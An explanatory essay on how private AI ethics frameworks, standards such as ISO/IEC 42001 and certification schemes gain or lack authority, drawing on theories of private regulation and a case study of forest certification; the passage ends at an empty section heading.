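# Why some private AI ethics frameworks gain authority while most are ignored

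## What are private AI ethics frameworks, and when does one have authority?

Private AI ethics frameworks are principles, codes of conduct, technical standards and certification schemes for artificial intelligence (AI) written by non-state bodies, such as technology companies, professional societies, standards organisations and campaign groups. There are now hundreds, most of them written after 2016. Lawyers class them as soft law, which Marchant defines in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* as instruments that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. Soft law also includes non-binding government guidance, so a count of soft law will exceed a count of private frameworks.

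Private regulation began long before AI. For decades, companies, campaigners and expert bodies have written rules for timber, coffee and factory management and monitored compliance across borders, a practice scholars call transnational private regulation. Some of those rules became a condition of doing business, but many others had no effect. It is hard to discuss why a given AI framework gains authority or is ignored without first defining some terms, because people use "ethics framework" for documents with quite different purposes.

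### Principles, codes, standards and the people who check them

A set of principles, such as the one Google published in 2018, names values and leaves readers to work out how to act on them. A code sets out how the members of a profession or the staff of a firm should behave. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, a learned society, adopted ethical guidelines of this sort in 2017. The line between the two is blurry, and a document's title doesn't reliably show which kind it is.

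A technical standard sets requirements specific enough to check. The main example in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2023. According to OIML's *International Standards on AI*, it requires an organisation to establish and keep improving a system for managing AI, with a framework for handling risk and a policy on responsible use. It is therefore a management-system standard, which governs how an organisation runs its procedures. It sets no level of performance for the organisation's products, so two companies could both meet it even if one sells a much less accurate model than the other.

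It also matters who does the checking. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's reference vocabulary, has three categories. In a first-party check, the provider examines its own product. A system card, in which an AI developer describes the tests it ran on its own model, is an example. The check is still first-party if the developer hires a consultant and controls the consultant's work. In a second-party check, the examiner has a user's interest in the product, as when a bank reviews a supplier's model before buying it. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) report in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* that leading firms now include criteria for responsible AI in their purchasing. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. An example is the November 2025 follow-up audit of Amazon's cloud business,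 AWS, against ISO/IEC 42001, which AWS says ended with no findings.

"Third-party" is therefore narrower than "outside". In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a regulator acting for consumers counts as a second party because it represents users. Independence means freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and the definition does not cover who pays the examiner.

Certification is the written assurance that follows a successful third-party check. ISO writes standards, but other organizations issue the certificates. In November 2024, Amazon's cloud business announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers four named services. StandardsPortal's *U.S. Conformity Assessment System* lists a company's own assurance separately, as a supplier's declaration of conformity.

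Accreditation bodies examine certifiers and confirm that they are competent and impartial. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reports that by November 2025 the British and Dutch accreditation bodies had both accredited the certifier BSI to issue certificates for ISO/IEC 42001. ISO (2025) had published a standard for such certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, that July. Under ISO/IEC's vocabulary, an accreditation body's authority can come from government, contracts, the owner of the scheme or market acceptance, so the body may have no state backing and rely only on buyers having come to trust it.

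All this machinery costs money, and there is demand for it because buyers cannot verify some qualities of a product even after using it. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni called these "credence qualities". A shopper can see an apple's colour before buying it and learn its taste by eating it, but cannot tell from the apple whether the grower sprayed the orchard.

AI products have many credence qualities, which buyers cannot verify even after use. A hospital that buys diagnostic software soon learns how fast it runs and may learn over the years how often it errs, but using it will never show whether the developer had patients' consent for the training data. A rejected job applicant sees only one decision, which cannot show whether the software turns down women more often than men. People in this position have to take somebody's word, and because a seller can easily make false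 claims, a credible outsider's word is worth paying for. But the care an auditor took is also a credence quality, since a certificate from a lax audit looks just like one from a strict audit. Accreditation is meant to address this, though it partly shifts the problem to the accreditor, whose work buyers cannot observe either.

### Four tests

People who call a framework "successful" may mean any of four things. *Uptake* is formal adoption, such as when an organisation signs the framework, obtains a certificate or cites it. *Compliance* is conduct that matches the framework's rules. A framework has *authority* when those it addresses treat its rules as binding and face consequences for ignoring them. Its *effect* is how much it changes the harm it targets, compared with what would have happened without it.

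A hypothetical company, Hollin, sells software that ranks job applicants. It signs an industry code that requires it to compare how often each release recommends men and women, and to hold back any release where the rates differ by more than five percentage points. Hollin passes the test of uptake by signing, but it fails on compliance if its managers then skip the check whenever a deadline is close. Sociologists call it decoupling when a company adopts a policy but its daily practice does not change.

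Suppose instead that Hollin tests every release because its chief engineer likes running the checks, which take an afternoon. When she leaves, her successor drops them. Neither customers nor the industry body complain, and nobody at the firm thinks it has done anything improper. While she was there, Hollin complied with a rule that had no authority over it. The code would have authority if, for example, a group of large employers refused to buy from any supplier that missed a test, and Hollin's staff knew this.

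Suppose Hollin does have those customers. It tests faithfully, and over a year the gap falls from twelve points to four. Its rivals never signed the code, but their gaps fall just as far because the whole industry switched to a better language model that spring. The code therefore had almost no effect, even though it had uptake, compliance and authority.

A framework does not have to pass one test to pass the next. Drivers often break speed limits and pay the fines, but the limits keep their authority. A framework can also affect firms that never adopted it, if an engineer reads it, is persuaded and changes the product. Authority does not require a state either. Marchant's example, in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, is stem cell research, where the top journals publish only scientists who can show that they followed the agreed research standards.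 A biologist who ignores those standards may be unable to publish there, even without breaking any law.

### What the inventories counted

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers tried several times to list the existing AI ethics frameworks. The lists are now out of date, but they are still the clearest evidence that some frameworks gain authority while most are ignored.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 AI ethics documents, including 19 from private companies and 18 from government agencies. Scholarly indexes do not cover such documents, so the researchers started with four web pages of links, which gave them 27. They found 28 more by searching Google for six phrases and checking results down to the 200th, 17 through references in the documents they already had, and a final 12 before 23 April 2019. They then coded the texts for the values in them. Transparency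 appeared in 73, and fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half. There was much less agreement on what those words meant or how anyone should act on them. The search covered only five European languages, so the true number of documents was surely higher. The study did not examine whether anybody obeyed them.

AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, gathered guidelines with the help of outside contributors and sorted them by whether the issuer had the means to ensure compliance. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) reports that only ten of more than 160 documents, or about 6%, had practical enforcement mechanisms. The bar was not especially high, since AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) treats a company's guideline as binding if an ethics board or ombudsperson can receive complaints and can at least question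 the company's decision. An issuer's size and prestige did not seem to help much in getting its guidelines adopted. Haas and Gießler note that Facebook, Google and Twitter did not implement the guidelines of IEEE, the largest professional association of engineers, although many of their own engineers belonged to it. The inventory eventually reached 173 entries by its own description (AlgorithmWatch gives 167 on the front page). AlgorithmWatch stopped taking submissions in April 2024, when it could no longer maintain the inventory.

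The largest list came from Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant at Arizona State University, who found 634 soft-law programmes on AI from 2001 to 2019. They included anything that met the definition of soft law and dealt with AI governance, so the list covers many government documents. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, they attribute 36% of the programmes to the public sector alone. *Soft law 2.0*, a summary of the same project, counts 344 recommendations or strategies, more than half the total, and 158 sets of principles. Only 60 were standards, 23 were codes or professional guidelines, and 16 were certification or voluntary programmes.

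About 30% of the 634 programmes publicly mentioned some mechanism of enforcement or implementation. This figure is higher than AlgorithmWatch's 6% mostly because Gutierrez and Marchant used a broader definition, which counted staff training, a budget or an internal "champion" as mechanisms. None of these penalises non-compliance. Some programmes may have had sanctions that they did not advertise, but those would not deter people who didn't know about them.

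*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* reviewed 112 documents from 25 countries. It found that companies' documents covered fewer ethical topics than those from governments and NGOs, engaged less with law, and came out of less participatory processes.

Many organisations wrote AI ethics rules with much the same values, but most included nothing that would make anyone follow them.

More recent counts cover tools and standards instead. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) uses a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. On 17 July 2025 the catalogue held 938 entries, including software and checklists, but only 24 were trust or quality marks. ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* lists more than 870 AI standards and related technical publications, some of them still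 in development, while AI Standards Hub's *Standards Database* lists a little over 500. According to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI had 44 published standards and 48 in preparation in July 2026. These counts suggest that effort has moved from stating values to writing specifications, although they cannot establish a trend because the catalogues have such different entry rules. Certification also still makes up a very small share of the OECD's list.

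### What a count leaves out

A document without sanctions may still have some effect. Although AlgorithmWatch has likened ethics guidelines to paper tigers, it argues that they shape research projects and expectations, and notes that companies now mention algorithmic bias almost by default when they introduce an AI system. It adds that employees, campaigners and academics can hold a company to a public vow, though a vow with no governance behind it invites suspicion of ethics-washing.

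The best evidence on what happens inside firms comes from Deng and colleagues, who reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in industry. Earlier studies often described company principles as disconnected from the daily work of technical teams. Studies since 2023 more often find people using guidelines, checklists and documentation templates, and adapting them to their own work. In one, practitioners said Google's *People + AI Guidebook* had revealed risks to customers that they had overlooked. This kind of influence can easily spread through colleagues to people who have never heard of the guidebook, and no inventory or citation count would detect it.

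This evidence may not support strong conclusions. Of the 161 studies, 106 relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so most of the evidence is what practitioners say about themselves. Experiments on whether a code changes people's decisions are a separate and much smaller literature. More than 120 of the studies also report that companies give AI ethics work a lower priority than other AI development. Where awareness has grown, the law may be the cause, since European practitioners often attributed theirs to the EU's data protection regulation. The inventories can't show whether a guideline has influence, because a listed guideline may have had no effect, or it may have changed a product through people who would never think to cite it.

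Uptake can be measured in several ways. Counting signatures is the easiest but least informative, since signing takes almost no effort. It also leaves out principles that a company writes for itself, which have no signatories.

Certificates are better, because the holder has had to pay for and pass an audit. ISO publishes a yearly survey of them, but Global STD's (2025) summary of the 2024 edition lists sixteen standards, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not among them. Certificates also vary in scope. Amazon's covers four services, but a simple tally would count it the same as one that covered everything a company does.

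Researchers can measure citation in law by searching statutes and regulations for a framework's name. This captures uptake by lawmakers rather than by companies. Each result has to be read individually, because a provision that protects firms from liability if they follow the framework matters far more than a passing mention in a preamble.

The remaining measure is a count of contract clauses that require suppliers to follow a framework. This would come closer to measuring authority than any of the others, because a supplier that breaks such a clause can lose the customer. It is also the hardest count to make, since companies seldom publish their contracts. Gutierrez's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (The Regulatory Review, 2022) approaches AI purchasing through the texts of soft-law programmes. That is practical, but those texts set out what buyers should demand, which may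 differ from what their contracts require.

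## Why would a company follow rules that no state imposes?

The simplest reason for a company to follow a private rule is that an important customer insists on it. Most theories of private regulation start from some such pressure, but they disagree about who applies it and whether it alone can explain why companies keep following some rules when nobody is pressuring them. Researchers developed these theories by studying forestry, farming and manufacturing, mostly between the 1990s and the 2010s, so AI frameworks are a fairly new test of them.

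### Pressure through the supply chain

*Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (2002), by the political scientist Benjamin Cashore, sets out the standard version of the supply-chain account, using forest certification as its main case. Campaign groups that could not get the laws they wanted turned to the market instead. If a large retailer will sell only certified goods, its wholesalers have to find certified producers. A producer must then change its practices or find another buyer, even if its government has never regulated those practices. Cashore called this "non-state market-driven" governance.

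*Can Non-State Certification Systems Bolster State-Centered Efforts to Promote Sustainable Development* (Levin, Cashore and Koppell, 2009) lists five features that separate non-state certification schemes from other private initiatives: (1) the state does not use its authority to make anyone join; (2) the scheme has standing procedures for making and revising its rules; (3) the rules address a social or environmental problem; (4) support comes from producers and buyers who weigh the costs and benefits of taking part; and (5) someone verifies that members comply. Most of the AI documents in the inventories would not qualify, because they have no such verification.

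Pressure from buyers can constrain a company as much as the law does. According to Vandenbergh's *Private Environmental Governance*, American companies report that supply-chain contracts regulate their use of toxic chemicals more than the federal toxics statute does. The comparison rests on the companies' own accounts and depends on how demanding the statute was, but it shows that managers can experience a contract as regulation.

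If Cashore is right, private rules should bind most strongly where many producers reach the public through a few large buyers with brands to protect. Hollin, the hypothetical seller of hiring software, would be easy to bind because it depends on big employers. A producer that sells to millions of scattered customers, and doesn't depend on any one of them, should be much harder to bind.

The pressure to join a certification scheme varies among companies in a supply chain. Lawson and Cashore, in *Company Choices on Sustainable Forestry Forest Certification*, suggest that a firm is more likely to join if campaigners have singled it out, and that a firm that wants to look like a leader will choose the strictest scheme available. They also expect a firm to leave if it believes it has been shut out of writing the rules. They drew these hypotheses partly from one forestry company, which stayed with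 a scheme in the United States but left the same scheme in eastern Canada, so that case cannot also be used to test them.

For Lawson and Cashore, a scheme has authority because individual companies consciously decide to take part. But Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that a rule has no meaningful authority over a company that asks before each decision whether obeying is still in its interest, because people under an authority let its decisions replace their own judgement.

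This standard for authority is rather strict. A supplier that would go bankrupt without its three largest customers has no real choice, and its staff will probably describe the customers' rules as obligations. Still, the objection does identify a weakness. If a company follows rules only because it benefits from doing so, the rules will lose their authority when the benefit ends, and a buyer can drop a requirement as quickly as it imposed one.

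### Three kinds of legitimacy

Cashore answered that a scheme also needs legitimacy. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane distinguish two senses of the word. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it does. Cashore's theory concerns the sociological sense. A scheme can have plenty of sociological legitimacy and still be badly run, or do nothing about the harm it is meant to address.

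In *Managing Legitimacy*, Suchman (1995) distinguished three kinds of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, and moral legitimacy rests on its approval. Cognitive legitimacy exists when an arrangement is so easy to understand and so familiar that people take it for granted.

Hollin's managers might support the industry code because large employers ask for it, which would give the code pragmatic legitimacy. If they also thought it wrong to sell software that favours men, the code would have moral legitimacy too. Eventually the test could become so routine in every release that nobody at the firm would think of skipping it, and the code would then have cognitive legitimacy.

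Purely pragmatic support will not survive the next round of budget cuts if the employers stop asking. Moral beliefs are more resilient, according to Schleifer's *Creating Legitimacy for Private Rules* (2015). Cognitive legitimacy probably lasts longest, because people do not reconsider rules they no longer notice, but a new scheme can hardly have it.

A scheme can also gain one kind of legitimacy by giving up another. Bowen (2019) identifies tensions between pragmatic and moral legitimacy in industry self-regulation, where firms band together to control their own conduct. A softer rule suits member firms better, but their critics think less of it for the same reason.

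*Can non‐state global governance be legitimate?* (2007) builds these ideas into three phases. By the end of the third, a scheme has what Bernstein and Cashore call political legitimacy, meaning that companies, campaigners and other interested groups form a community that accepts shared rule as appropriate and justified.

Levin and colleagues describe who joins in each phase. The first members are companies that campaigners have shamed or boycotted, and companies that already meet much of the standard. Demand for certified goods is still too weak to attract other companies, so the scheme occupies a niche. In the second phase, it tries to recruit firms that would find compliance expensive. Unless certified goods fetch a higher price, those firms will stay out until the scheme relaxes its standard. If it refuses, industry associations may set up an easier rival. Governments may then regulate,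 or the rival standards may compete for years. If the scheme avoids these outcomes, it wins broad support and enters the third phase, in which companies and their critics both treat it as the proper place to settle disputes.

Bernstein and Cashore argue that self-interest alone cannot explain the later phases, because by then members increasingly ask what is appropriate as well as what benefits them. This is plausible but hard to test, since companies that obey out of habit and those that obey out of prudence behave alike until obeying becomes expensive.

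The sequence is also hard to refute, because the proposed outcomes cover nearly everything that could happen. Levin and colleagues list five futures that scholars have proposed for these schemes: full legitimacy, a strong niche, a weak system, a hybrid with government, or a government takeover. They add a sixth, in which a private scheme repairs the side effects of a public agreement. The narrower claims are more useful. One is that if most of the first members already met the standard, comparing members with non-members will make a young scheme look more effective than it is. Another is that a scheme that grows without a price premium should become easier to comply with as it grows.

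According to Bernstein, campaign groups tend to value accountability and participation in a rule-maker, while businesses may care more about efficiency and fair competition, so no single approach makes a rule-maker legitimate to every audience. States also influence who counts as a rule-maker. For example, the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade defines what a body must do to qualify as a legitimate setter of standards.

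### Certificates as signals

Even when a rule-maker is legitimate, buyers still need to know which companies follow its rules. Economists call this a signalling problem. Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973 to explain how a degree could help employers identify able workers even if those workers had learned nothing useful while earning it. A signal works if it is easy to send for those who have the quality and hard for those who lack it.

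Suppose a certificate is worth 10 to the firm that holds it, in higher prices or extra sales. A careful firm already tests its products and keeps good records, so meeting the standard costs it only 4. A careless firm would have to rebuild its procedures, at a cost of 14. The careful firm gains 6 by complying and the careless one would lose 4, so only the careful firm applies. Buyers can then rely on the certificate without inspecting either company.

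This sorting works as long as the certificate is worth between 4 and 14. At 15, both firms would comply, so buyers could no longer use it to tell them apart, but the careless firm would have improved its practices. At 10, the careless firm carries on as before. A certificate can therefore be perfectly informative and still do very little to reduce the harm, unless enough buyers stop buying from the careless firm.

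Now let the careless firm fake compliance at a cost of 2, by preparing paperwork for the auditor and changing nothing else. The auditor catches it with probability p. If that happens, it loses the certificate and pays a penalty of 5. Its expected gain from faking is

10(1 − p) − 2 − 5p = 8 − 15p

Faking is profitable on average whenever p is below 8/15, or about 53%, so an auditor who catches half of all fakes is not quite good enough to deter it. If the auditor catches only one in five, faking brings in 5 on average, nearly as much as the 6 that the careful firm earns honestly. Below 2/15, about 13%, faking beats honest compliance even for the careful firm. Heavier penalties can make up for weak audits. With a penalty of 30 instead of 5, faking stops being profitable once the auditor catches 20% of fakes.

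The certificate has so far been worth 10, but its value will fall once buyers learn that fakes are common. Suppose a market has 100 careful firms and 200 careless ones, and the auditor catches 20% of fakes. If every careless firm cheats, 160 of them keep their certificates. Buyers would pay nothing for a certificate they knew was fake, but they know only how common fakes are. Since 100 of the 260 remaining certificates are honest, buyers will pay 10 × 100/260, or about 3.8, for any one of them. Careful firms spend 4 to comply, so they now lose money and stop complying. Once no honest certificates are left, the certificate is worth nothing.

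A somewhat better auditor, one that catches 30% of fakes, changes the outcome because cheating then pays only while the certificate is worth more than 5. No more careless firms start cheating once half of the certificates are fake, and the careful firms still make a profit of 1. With these costs, an auditor that catches more than 2/9 of fakes, or about 22%, stops cheating from spreading far enough to destroy the certificate. At lower rates, the certificate fails if there are enough careless firms. A scheme can therefore survive with audits far too weak to eliminate cheating, though its certificate will be worth much less to honest firms.

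The model's numbers are invented, and the thresholds depend on them. The model also assumes that buyers know how common fakes are. In practice, buyers may take years to find out, while cheats benefit from the scheme's old reputation. The model also treats the auditor as disinterested, but in most real schemes the audited company pays the auditor.

### Clubs with a shared reputation

In the last example the careful firms lost money because of what other firms did. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash built their theory around this dependence, treating a voluntary programme as a club. In economics, a club good is one that non-members cannot use and that members can share without using it up, like an uncrowded golf course. In *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash 2013), the good is the programme's brand. Members get the use of it mainly by following the rules, and any fee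 is usually small compared with the cost of compliance. When the rules cut pollution, the public gets cleaner air, and members get the goodwill of customers, lenders and regulators. A company could make the same promises alone, but outsiders would have less reason to believe them, because a company can change its own policy more easily than a club's rules.

Potoski and Prakash see four ways for a club to fail: nobody is willing to pay to set it up, too few firms join, members shirk, or customers don't reward members even when all of them behave well.

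Stricter rules earn each member more goodwill but attract fewer members. Having many members is useful because buyers are more likely to recognise a badge that many firms display, although a badge that every firm displays no longer distinguishes any of them. LEED, a certificate for green buildings, partly avoids this trade-off between strictness and size by offering four grades, from Certified up to Platinum.

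Potoski and Prakash list outside audits, disclosure of the results and sanctions as remedies for shirking. In the signalling model, audits raise the chance of catching a cheat, sanctions raise the penalty, and disclosure lets customers impose their own. These remedies assume that firms shirk because it is profitable. Some sociologists rely more on shared norms within an industry, and a third possibility is that firms do not know how to comply. A small supplier that joined because its biggest customer insisted may lack the staff to do what it has promised, in which case heavier fines will not help it comply.

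Members and buyers also have to trust whoever runs the club. Once a programme has a good reputation, its sponsors could quietly weaken the rules. They could also tighten them after members have spent money they cannot recover. Sponsors can reassure both sides by making the rules hard to change. ISO, for instance, requires approval from two-thirds of the members who worked on a standard and three-quarters of all members voting.

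A club's brand can influence regulators as well as customers. The US Environmental Protection Agency promised no favours to companies that joined its 33/50 programme, which asked them to cut toxic emissions. Yet Potoski and Prakash cite research in which inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants after the programme and rose by 8% for other companies. A company may therefore join a voluntary scheme to reduce inspections, regardless of what its customers think.

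The club theory and simple signalling also differ on which firms should be keenest to join. If a certificate is worth the same to every firm, the best performers gain most from it because compliance costs them least. But Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, found that ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, appealed most to firms with middling records, and less to leaders or laggards. One explanation is that leaders are already known for their performance. Potoski and Prakash argue elsewhere that a certificate is worth most to firms with no other way to show that they perform well, such as exporters in countries where foreign buyers expect poor performance.

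### Conflict, and who gets to write the rules

Signalling and club theory both present certification as a solution to an information problem. The sociologist Tim Bartley, in *Institutional Emergence in an Era of Globalization* (2007), objected that this leaves out the politics. He studied certification in timber and clothing and found that it grew out of conflict. Campaigners attacked well-known companies over deforestation and sweatshops. Free-trade rules and a general preference for market solutions discouraged governments from restricting imports, and some governments supported private schemes instead. Companies joined at least as much to settle these conflicts as to advertise their good conduct. Schneiberg and Bartley (2008) describe a wider pattern in which freer markets have brought more regulation, both within countries and across borders.

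Bartley did not reject the market account altogether. His later review, *Transnational Corporations and Global Governance*, treats companies that push standards through their supply chains as exercising a form of private authority. The disagreement is about where the pressure came from, and it can be tested. If certification solves an information problem, it should appear wherever buyers care about a quality they cannot verify, even without protests. If it settles conflicts, it should follow campaigns and blocked laws, and companies should lose interest when the campaigns end.

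A company may also join a programme to prevent a law. Potoski and Prakash accept that some programmes impose no real obligations and exist to give an impression of good conduct, but they argue that this cannot explain why campaign groups hostile to business have founded their own. They think founders' motives matter less than results, since a programme founded to prevent regulation can become a serious one.

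*The New Global Rulers* (2011), by Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, examines a less public kind of contest within ISO, IEC and the board that writes international accounting standards. Most participants in these bodies agree that a common standard would be useful, but they compete over whose practice it will follow. A company that already works the way the standard prescribes avoids the switching costs its competitors have to pay.

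Büthe and Mattli argued that the winners in international standard-setting are those who learn early what is on the agenda and can present a united position. European firms tended to do better at ISO and IEC than American ones. In Europe, national standards bodies co-ordinate domestic interests and represent them on the international committees, whereas American standard-setters compete with one another. Such a standard can gain authority simply because everyone benefits from using the same one, and still favour the firms that sent people to the first meetings. If the argument carries over to AI, early participants will have shaped much of ISO/IEC 42001.

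Some of these accounts are compatible. Grabs, Auld and Cashore argue in *Private regulation, public policy, and the perils of adverse ontological selection* that scholars draw different conclusions from the same evidence because they begin with different assumptions. They differ on whether to explain events by individual choices or by the structures around the people choosing, and on whether to study one moment or a history. For example, the signalling model can be used to predict who will buy a certificate that already has value, while Bartley studies how certificates came to have value.

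### With or without a mandate from states

Jessica Green, in *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014), divided private authority into two kinds by its source. Authority is delegated when states or an intergovernmental body hand a task to a private organisation, and entrepreneurial when a private organisation writes rules without being asked and then has to win followers. Green collected 119 private environmental regulations from 1950 to 2009, of which 107 dated from the 1990s and 2000s. *Field Recognition and the State Prerogative* (2017), Klaus Dingwerth's article on how private rule-makers justify themselves, relies on her evidence.

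Green's case study of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a method for counting a company's emissions, shows how an entrepreneur can succeed. Two private organisations, an environmental research institute and a business council, began it without a mandate from any government. Governments had negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, which made limits on carbon more likely, so companies wanted a way to count their emissions. In her account, the method became the usual one because demand was strong and no other organisation, public or private, had the expertise to supply it. There would have been much less demand without the governments' involvement.

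Early private rule-makers without a mandate often justified themselves as democratic, citing open procedures and votes for everyone affected. Dingwerth finds that newer schemes rely less on such claims. The Forest Stewardship Council, founded in 1993, emphasises that environmental, social and economic interests have equal rights in its decisions. Later schemes for palm oil, cotton and sugarcane mention their range of members more briefly and stress their performance.

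His first reason is that the pioneers had to show that a private body could make rules for others at all, and later schemes no longer had to. His second is that private rule-makers have also moved into areas such as climate change, where governments have already agreed on goals. There they can justify themselves by helping to meet those goals, and expertise matters more than balanced voting. By the same reasoning, an AI standard that helps companies comply with an existing law should have less need of a democratic process behind it than one that fills a gap in the law.

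Dingwerth's evidence is fairly thin. He compared how a handful of organisations describe themselves on their websites and in reports to their umbrella body, but these descriptions don't show what their audiences believe. He also could not establish that the pioneers had changed their tone. The Marine Stewardship Council, an early scheme for fisheries, still reported on its inclusiveness in more detail than many newer schemes. Fair trade never relied much on democratic claims, because its supporters argued that its principles were right.

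Fair procedures may be rarer than such descriptions suggest, and not only in AI ethics. Schleifer cites an analysis of 426 voluntary sustainability standards, of which only 30 (7%) had clear procedures for settling disputes.

### Conditions to test

The theories suggest several conditions that should be present where a private framework gains authority and absent where companies ignore it. Meeting these conditions does not show that a framework is effective.

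1. A party that the company cannot easily do without, such as a large buyer, an insurer or a regulator, asks for compliance. A framework that binds companies with nobody of this kind behind it would count heavily against the supply-chain theory.
2. An outsider can check the rules, and cheating does not pay once the chance of detection and the penalty are taken together.
3. Careful firms can comply for less than the recognition is worth to them, and careless firms cannot get the same recognition cheaply. Signing a set of principles fails on the second count because it costs everyone next to nothing.
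4. Before they joined, companies were under attack from campaigners or expected a law. If frameworks take hold just as often in quiet industries, Bartley's account does not extend to them.
5. Buyers do not accept an easier rival as equivalent.
6. The companies that have to follow the rules and the critics of those companies both accept the rule-maker. They may do so because they have a vote, because they trust its expertise or because it is carrying out something that states have already agreed.

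## How did forest certification gain its authority?

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) sets environmental and social standards for managing forests, and wood from forests that meet them can carry its label. Environmental groups, foresters, certifiers and a few retailers founded it in 1993. It became a model for later schemes covering fish, palm oil and cotton. FSC gained authority mainly because campaigners attacked large retailers, which responded by asking their suppliers for certified wood. Shoppers played little part. It is much less clear how much certification has reduced forest loss.

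### From failed treaties to buyers' groups

In the late 1980s, campaigners in Europe and the United States called for boycotts of tropical timber. Some small woodworking firms wanted an alternative and suggested an independent body to check which timber was really sustainable. In 1990 the Rainforest Alliance, an American environmental group, certified the state-run teak plantations of Java.

Many environmental groups would have preferred a treaty. Bartley's *Rules without Rights* describes how they pushed for action through the International Tropical Timber Organization, an intergovernmental body, and for a binding forest convention at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Both efforts failed. It was also hard for one country to act alone. Austria required labels on tropical timber and raised the tariff on it, but repealed these laws once it became clear that other countries would challenge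 them as discriminatory trade barriers. The trade rules did not bind private bodies, so Austria gave about $1.2 million to the emerging FSC instead.

The conservation group WWF did much of the work of setting up FSC. Few customers were asking for certified wood, so the Ford Foundation, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and other foundations helped WWF organise companies into "buyers' groups". Meanwhile, the Rainforest Action Network and ForestEthics ran aggressive campaigns against large retailers and brands, including one that accused the American chain Home Depot of destroying old-growth forests. Bartley compares the two efforts to a "good cop-bad cop" routine, since a company under attack from one set of campaigners could turn to another for a way out. Research described in *Emerging Private Governance* (Auld 2012) found that American foundations also helped to organise and fund the hostile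 campaigns.

Home Depot, its British counterpart B&Q, Ikea and the office supplier Staples all came to promote FSC certification in their supply chains. This history fits two of the theories of private regulation well. Campaigns and blocked laws came first, as Bartley's theory predicts, and large buyers then passed the pressure on to producers, as Cashore's theory predicts. But Bartley and Cashore developed their theories partly by studying forestry, so FSC's success is weak evidence for either.

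### How the scheme works

FSC divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal weight, so timber companies cannot outvote everyone else by joining in large numbers. FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists more than 1,200 members in over 90 countries. Before the General Assembly in Panama City in October 2025, members debated 49 motions. They voted on 36 and passed 16.

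The standards rest on ten principles, which cover matters such as workers' rights, Indigenous peoples' rights and the protection of forests with high conservation value. They also restrict clearing natural forest for plantations. National groups are supposed to turn the principles into indicators that suit local conditions, but this took a long time. Bartley notes that in 2006, 73 countries had certified forests, but only 23 national or regional standards had been approved. Even where national groups exist, auditors keep a good deal of discretion.

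FSC does not inspect forests itself. As Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015), in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, explain, the work falls to independent, accredited certifiers. An audit runs as follows:

1. The certifier examines the forest against FSC's criteria before issuing a certificate.
2. If it finds problems, it issues "corrective action requests", which list the changes that the managers must make to obtain or keep the certificate.
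3. The certificate lasts five years, and the certifier inspects the forest every year during that time.
4. Managers who do not fix problems promptly can lose the certificate. To keep it beyond five years, they must go through a new audit.

A certificate for the forest would be of little use to Home Depot if a sawmill then mixed the wood with timber from elsewhere. Manufacturers, processors and traders therefore need a chain-of-custody certificate, which shows that they track certified material. If one firm in the chain has no certificate, the next one generally cannot sell the wood as certified, so a retailer's request can reach companies it has never dealt with. FSC also has a "controlled wood" certificate, which lets manufacturers mix certified wood with some kinds of uncertified wood.

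Suspending certificates in Java changed how the state forestry company policed its plantations, but it did not settle who had a right to the land. By 2001, the company's armed guards were clashing violently with villagers, and the Rainforest Alliance suspended its certificates. Several forests regained them after the company disarmed its guards and began sharing production with local people. According to Bartley, however, the villagers still had little control over the land.

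### The industry's rival schemes

FSC's rules would have been expensive for many landowners and timber companies to follow. Industry associations, and sometimes governments, soon set up alternatives in the United States, Canada, Germany, Sweden, Malaysia and Brazil. The American forest industry's trade association launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in the mid-1990s. Many of these schemes later joined the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), an umbrella body for national schemes.

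The rivals' early rules were looser than FSC's. SFI at first relied largely on companies' own reports, and outside audits were optional. Auld cites several studies that found weaker requirements in schemes that businesses founded or controlled. Many retailers nevertheless adopted purchasing policies that accepted either FSC or PEFC.

The easier industry schemes did not drive out the stricter FSC. Critics kept comparing the schemes in public, which pushed the industry schemes to raise their standards, according to research that Auld cites. FSC also made concessions, revising its labelling rules to increase its market share. Bartley describes the result as something of a "race to the middle", although FSC's strict standards for forest management generally survived. Some observers worried, however, that FSC was diluting those standards as its certified area grew quickly in Russia, Brazil and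 Canada.

Auld also cites research, some of it on coffee, in which competition between schemes lowered standards. In forestry, the industry schemes probably improved because campaigners could still embarrass retailers that relied on a weak label.

It should be hard for a private framework to gain authority if buyers accept an easier rival as equivalent. FSC is a partial exception, because it kept growing even though many buyers accepted PEFC, an easier rival. But that acceptance limited FSC's authority, because a supplier whose customers take either label can ignore FSC's rules without losing sales.

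### Where the certified forests are

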